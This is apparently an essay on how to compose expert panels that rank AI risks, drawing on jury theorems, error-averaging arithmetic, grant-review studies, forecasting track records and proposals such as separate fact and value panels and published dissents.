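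Scientific journals provide some evidence that one unusual member can make a difference. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviews 52 published experiments on how scientists judge one another's work. In one, three medical journals randomly assigned 400 papers to their usual reviewers, either alone or with a librarian who specialized in literature searches. Editors were 13.8 percentage points more likely to reject papers in the librarian group at the first decision after review. The experimenters found no measurable improvement in the papers that survived, but Boudreau suggests that the librarians may have helped editors reject weak papers by exposing their flaws. An extra reviewer of another kind might also have had some effect.

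In a well-known argument for diversity, Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in 2004 that a diverse group can outperform a group of the best individual problem solvers. In their computer model, problem solvers look for the highest number in a long list of numbers arranged in a circle. Each can check only a few fixed distances ahead, and moves whenever it finds a higher number. When one gets stuck, the next continues from the same place. The best individual solvers tend to check similar distances and so get stuck in the same places, which is why a randomly chosen group often reaches a higher number than a group of the best.

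In 2014, the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the theorem that Hong and Page presented with their model. Hong and Page assumed that whenever one solver is stuck short of the best answer, another solver in the pool can make progress. They then compared many copies of the single best solver with a group large enough to include those other solvers. That group is bound to do better than one individual, and Thompson argued that the theorem proves nothing more. She also argued that the theorem is unrelated to the computer experiment, and that the experiment doesn't support the social lessons Hong and Page drew from it.

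Romaniega (2023) extends the criticism to Hélène Landemore, arguing that she misstated the theorem and misused its assumptions in her case for democratic decision-making. Mayo-Wilson defends the more modest conclusion that Hong and Page showed that choosing the best individuals doesn't produce the best team for every task. It does for some tasks, such as a relay race, where the fastest runners make the fastest team.

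Even the modest conclusion may not carry over to AI risks. All the solvers in the model can immediately see which of two answers scores higher, so they adopt a better one whenever someone finds it. Panel members can't check a colleague's claim about loss of control as easily, and real groups often neglect what only one member knows.

### Voting on facts

Estimating a risk differs from noticing one because every member's mistakes can affect the estimate. The oldest theory of group accuracy is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. Suppose a panel votes on a factual question with two possible answers, such as whether a certain AI model can help a novice make a nerve agent. If each member has a 60 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, a majority of 11 members will be right 75 percent of the time and a majority of 101 members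 98 percent of the time. But if each member has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the figures fall to 25 and 2 percent, so a large panel of people who are usually wrong would do much worse than one of them alone.

Condorcet concluded that larger groups are more reliable and that enormous groups are practically infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls these conclusions controversial. Both depend on the members' errors being independent. Experts who trained in the same departments and read the same studies are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

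Suppose that on half of all questions, every member follows the same influential study, which is right 60 percent of the time. On the other half they judge independently, as before. Each member is still right 60 percent of the time, but a panel of 11 is now right only 68 percent of the time, and no panel of any size can exceed 80 percent. Under more realistic assumptions, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) similarly proved that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups.

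Shared errors can make a majority less accurate than a single member. For example, three people might all answer the same 40 percent of questions correctly. On each of the remaining questions, only one of them knows the answer, and each is equally likely to be that person. Each member is then right 60 percent of the time, but the majority is right only 40 percent of the time.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's later chapter, *Jury Theorems*, argues that independence and competence conflict. If all the members have seen the same misleading study, we can treat their remaining errors as independent by taking that study as given. But each member is then more likely to be wrong than right on that question, so the theorem no longer applies.

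### Averaging numbers

Most risk panels estimate numbers, and a simple identity shows how differences between members affect the accuracy of their average:

group's squared error = average squared error of the members − spread of their estimates

The spread is the average squared difference between each member's estimate and the group's average. The identity always holds because each member's error is the group's error plus that member's difference from the group's average, and these differences sum to zero.

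Suppose four panels estimate how many hospitals will have to close temporarily next year because of AI-aided cyberattacks, and the answer turns out to be 20:

| Panel | Estimates | Average | Members' average squared error | Spread | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar engineers | 26, 28, 30, 32 | 29 | 86 | 5 | 81 |
| Broad panel | 6, 14, 28, 36 | 21 | 138 | 137 | 1 |
| Better-informed engineers | 18, 20, 22, 24 | 21 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
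| The same engineers and a poor guesser | 18, 20, 22, 24, 61 | 29 | 341 | 260 | 81 |

Each member of the broad panel is less accurate than the first group of engineers, but the panel's average estimate is much more accurate because its members err in opposite directions. The better-informed engineers' average is equally accurate, with very little spread in their estimates. Adding a poor guesser to their panel greatly increases the spread but makes the average worse. Diversity improves an estimate only if it increases the spread by more than it increases the members' individual errors.

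An appointer can't know the members' errors in advance, but might be able to guess how large and how similar they will be. Suppose a panel has *n* members whose errors average out to zero in the long run, have a standard deviation of σ, and have a correlation of ρ with one another. (A correlation of 0 means that one member's error tells us nothing about another's, and 1 means that they move in perfect step.) The expected squared error of the panel's average is then:

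σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

A panel of twelve similar experts, each with a typical error of 10 and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, has a mean squared error of about 54, or a typical panel error of about 7.4. That is no more accurate than two independent experts of the same ability. A broad panel of twelve with a correlation of only 0.1 would have a typical panel error of about 6.3, even if each member's typical error were 15. The similar experts would do better only if the broad panel's members had typical errors above about 17.6.

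A panel of similar experts should do better than a broad one when its members know far more than outsiders and share few mistakes. For familiar risks like credit card fraud, we could use past forecasts to estimate how much more the experts know and how many mistakes they share. We can't do this for a catastrophe that has never happened, because we have no past errors to compare.

### What close experts know, and whom they favor

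The best evidence on the benefits of close expertise comes from medical research grants. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, studied almost 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists score proposals in their field. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if they had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

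Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of close permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones. She couldn't simply compare applicants with and without close reviewers, because better scientists get more citations. She measured the quality of proposals, including rejected ones, by citations of papers the applicants published on the same topic soon after the review. Many of these papers appeared even without a grant, because scientists often apply with nearly finished research.

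Reviewers were biased in favor of applicants they were close to. Each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, so a 20 percent chance would become about 20.6 percent. Improving the proposal by a quarter of a standard deviation would have had the same effect. But close reviewers were also better informed, since the link between a proposal's quality and its success was over 50 percent stronger when at least one permanent member was close to the applicant. Among applications for new projects, a close permanent member mainly helped the best quarter and, if anything, slightly hurt the worst.

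Li estimated that removing the influence of close reviewers would lower the quality of funded research by 2 to 3 percent. The published version of her study, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes that the benefits of expertise only "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013) reports her warning that bias might do more harm than expertise does good in an area like financial regulation. AI companies' employees may be more like bankers advising on bank rules than scientists reviewing a colleague's grant.

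Even the reviewers with less closely related expertise were scientists in the same broad field, so the study doesn't compare experts with laypeople. Each committee considered only one theme, such as how cells send signals. None had to decide whether cancer deserved more money than heart disease, where bias toward one's own field could do more damage. Li's results therefore support using specialists in each AI risk to assess that risk separately, but provide little evidence about who should rank loss of control against job loss.

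Other experts judge work in their own field more harshly. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned medical researchers to score short proposals without knowing who had written them. Reviewers whose expertise was closest to a proposal scored it nearly a point lower than the most distant reviewers, while scores for a single proposal typically varied by 1.7 points. In simulations that used only the closest reviewers, proposals moved by more than 30 places in the ranking. The researchers suggest that close experts notice more flaws. The reviewers also couldn't favor people whose work they knew, which may explain why the results differ from Li's.

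Either kind of bias can distort a ranking if each risk has its own raters, as in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. One solution is to have specialists brief the whole panel and then have every member rate every risk.

Specialists also don't always follow the evidence in their own field. Fretheim and colleagues describe a study in which experts' recommendations for treating heart attacks often contradicted the combined results of clinical trials. In another study, experts who reviewed research on their own subject held stronger opinions beforehand, spent less time on the review and used less systematic methods. A panel of similar specialists may therefore benefit from a statistician. Boudreau describes an experiment at a Spanish medical journal in which adding a statistical reviewer improved papers' scores by about 5.5 points, a modest gain from an average starting score of 84.5.

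### Who forecast AI progress best?

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd calculates that anyone who had expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true within six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

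| Forecast | Made by | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Best score on the FrontierMath test at the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
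| Annual revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | The team behind *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

A small team of specialists with similar views forecast AI progress better than larger and more varied groups did. The team wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. Two of its members, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had reached about 65 percent of the pace the team predicted, and later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. Despite the team's overestimate, Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

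However, the forecasts covered a single period in which AI progress sped up, so anyone who always expects fast progress would have scored well. The forecasts were also closely related, so being right on ten of them is much weaker evidence than being right on ten unrelated questions.

Earlier results are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers to a survey with the best results at the end of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the best result was 40.7 percent. But the forecasts were about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Participants in an older forecasting tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in things like computing power, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy.

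The Forecasting Research Institute has also scored the short-term questions from its existential risk tournament. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more.

These scores are mostly about what AI can do, which is only one part of a risk. For AI to help terrorists release a virus, a model must give useful instructions, someone must want to use them, the virus must work, and public health measures must fail. AI researchers are probably best at judging the first step, but the others call for specialists in terrorism, virology and public health. Although they underestimated what AI can do, most forecasters in Todd's comparison correctly expected that it would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment. A panel could assign each step to a few similar experts and still be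 broad overall.

Panels may soon depend less on their own members for estimates. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. A team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. But it is less clear how well AI systems answer the conditional questions that a panel must consider when choosing between policies, such as how much a licensing law would reduce the chance of an attack. Someone still has to decide which risks to ask about, too.

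### Is research on catastrophic AI risk too uniform?

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argued that a small community with similar views had too much influence on the study of existential risk. They tied much of its work to the moral view that extinction would be especially terrible because it would prevent vast numbers of future people from living. Most people don't share this view. Cremer and Kemp wanted a wider range of methods and funders, and more democratic control. Lazar and Nelson (2023) similarly argued in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a short article in *Science*, that no group of experts should decide alone which AI risks count, especially not technologists.

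If these critics are right, the problem matters even if every researcher is highly capable. Under the formula for correlated errors, twelve people who rely on the same few arguments may provide little more information than two. Such overlap can arise through recruitment. In the adversarial collaboration by Rosenberg and colleagues, staff at a major funder of AI safety research had recommended many of the concerned participants.

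One reply is that people don't need an unusual moral outlook to worry about AI catastrophe. Anyone who sees even a 1 percent chance of a disaster that kills most people in the next few decades has reason to fear for themselves and their children. The concern has also spread well beyond one community. The international experts in the Delphi study rated dangerous capabilities among the most severe risks, and most respondents in the Swiss survey were highly concerned about uncontrollable AI.

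Researchers may also agree because they have seen the same good evidence. Astronomers all expect the same eclipse, for example, and their thousands of correct predictions are a reason to trust that agreement rather than attribute it to their being too similar. There is no such record for predictions of AI catastrophe.

One partial test of the researchers' view is whether outsiders who study the arguments move toward it, as they should if the evidence is compelling. In the tournament, the superforecasters had months to consider the experts' arguments and still thought AI-caused extinction far less likely than the experts did. That is evidence against the researchers' view, though the superforecasters have a weaker record on AI progress, which they underestimated more than the experts did. The accuracy record so far doesn't justify leaving either group off a panel, and including both would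 show a minister how much the estimate depends on who made it.

### Weighing unlike harms

Ranking risks requires judging how bad each harm is, even when the estimates are perfect. Suppose experts agree that over the next five years there is a 1 percent chance of an AI-aided attack that kills a million people, and a 40 percent chance that AI will put five million people out of work. The expected harm is 10,000 deaths from the attack and two million lost jobs. Someone would rank the attack first only if they considered one death worse than 200 lost jobs.

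Virologists and labor economists have no special knowledge of how many lost jobs are as bad as one death. Jury theorems about group accuracy don't help either because, as Dietrich and Spiekermann point out, they assume an objectively correct answer. Even if moral questions have correct answers, as some philosophers believe, we would still need a way to tell who gets them right more often, and there is no list of past answers to check.

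The case for a broad panel is therefore strongest here, though it rests more on fairness than on accuracy. People who would bear a harm have a claim to influence how much it counts. Experts can still help by describing what each harm would be like, because someone who has never thought about long-term unemployment may underrate it.

It is hard to keep these value judgments out of the estimates. Leaving loneliness off the Delphi study's severity scale, for example, was already part of the value judgment. A broad group would be most useful before the experts start work, when it can still change which harms they measure.

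### Winning acceptance, and the costs of breadth

A ranking has little effect if the people who must act on it reject it. Eccles and colleagues repeat the usual argument in medicine that each profession is more likely to follow a guideline it helped to write. That is plausible, but groups can also support a document without having a seat among its drafters, as most Western developers of general-purpose AI did with Europe's code of practice.

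Broader panels also tend to be larger, which leaves each member less time to speak. In a two-hour meeting, 12 members can each speak for ten minutes, but 40 members get only three minutes each. Eccles and colleagues put the best size for a small group at eight to ten people, because larger groups may lack cohesion and be difficult to lead. A review that Fretheim and colleagues cite suggests that reliability falls quickly below about six members and improves little above 12. A panel of 12 has to leave out some countries, professions and affected groups.

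Recruiting rare specialists can also be slow. In the experiment with librarians, editors sent eight or more invitations for several papers, and nearly a fifth of the papers that should have had a librarian never got one. If the panel must also be unanimous, a broad membership encourages vague wording.

Secret information is a stronger reason to keep some panels small. A group assessing whether a model can help build a weapon may need to see the dangerous instructions. If each member had a 1 percent chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak would be 11 percent for a panel of 12 and 33 percent for a panel of 40. Security clearance also takes time and excludes some people. But these are reasons for a small group only to assess the model, and a broader group could rank the risk after reading an unclassified summary.

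Some panel members are included only as tokens. Eccles and colleagues describe an English program that tried several ways of involving patients in writing medical guidelines. Individual patients on the panels spoke infrequently and struggled with the technical language. They contributed most about patient education, but nobody acted on what they said. Patients in a series of workshops made relevant suggestions once staff had explained the methods, though this took a lot of staff time. An experienced patient advocate was confident enough to speak on an ordinary panel. A single citizen on an AI panel might need similar preparation, and a body that can't provide it might learn more from a separate workshop.

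### Dividing the work

A body could assign each task to the members best suited to it. One way is to let experts advise without voting, as the British health guideline agency NICE did. Fretheim and colleagues report that NICE's experts were also not supposed to help write the final recommendations.

Li's theoretical model shows when a biased expert's advice is useful. For example, suppose a committee will pay for a program to monitor AI agents only if it expects a benefit of at least 50 points. The true benefit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80, so without advice the committee would expect 40 and refuse. An expert knows the true benefit but would personally gain the equivalent of 10 points from the program, and so recommends it whenever the benefit is above 40. The committee knows about this bias, but a recommendation still implies a benefit between 40 and 80, or 60 on average,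 so the committee pays.

If the expert's personal gain were 40 points, they would recommend any program with a benefit above 10. A recommendation would imply an average benefit of only 45, so the committee would ignore it. The advice stops being useful when the personal gain exceeds 30 points. Removing an expert's vote therefore doesn't make the advice honest, and voters need to know the expert's interests to judge how much to trust it.

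Fretheim and colleagues support NICE's approach by citing its good reputation rather than a trial. A simple experiment would be to give some panels voting experts and others non-voting experts, then compare their recommendations on the same evidence.

A second design uses separate panels for facts and values. Scientists would estimate the probability and size of each harm, and a broader group, perhaps drawn by lot, would decide how much each harm matters. The International AI Safety Report and the summits work a little like this, with scientists assessing the evidence in the report and governments choosing priorities at the summits. But governments don't have to explain how they used the report, and the Delhi declaration mentioned hardly any of the dangers it describes. In a better version, the broader group could choose which harms to measure and send questions back to the scientists, but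 it would have to explain any ranking that departs from their estimates.

The evidence for this design is indirect. In McClellan and Brook's study, doctors estimated probabilities separately from their overall ratings, which shows that experts can separate the two tasks but doesn't show that doing so improves decisions. There is also little research on involving the public. Eccles and colleagues cite a review that found only six randomized trials of consumer involvement in health decisions, none of them about guidelines.

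Parallel panels have been tested more, mainly to measure reliability, as in the study by Shekelle and colleagues. A government could do the same with four panels, two of AI researchers and two mixed. If the two mixed panels disagreed with each other as much as they did with the researchers, the government would have little reason to attribute the difference between the two types to their makeup. The main drawbacks are the money and expert time required, and a small country might not have enough specialists for four panels.

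Panels should record their first estimates before they see anyone else's, because sharing estimates too early would make the panels less independent. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators saw other experts' scores for research projects and could revise their own. They were more likely to lower a score after seeing lower scores than to raise one after seeing higher scores. It made no measurable difference whether the other experts worked in similar fields.

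Publishing dissents is the easiest of these designs to adopt. The American air pollution committee did this in 2022, so anyone could see that all its members wanted a tighter limit and how much they disagreed about what it should be. The UN's AI panel reported only a broad consensus.

Publishing dissents also reduces the need for vague wording, because members who object can explain why without blocking the sentence. But named dissenters may face pressure from their employers or governments, and some might stay silent. A panel could avoid much of this by publishing the number of dissenters and their reasons without their names. The effect on wording would be fairly easy to test by telling half of a set of panels in advance that they may publish dissents, then comparing how specific all the panels' reports are.
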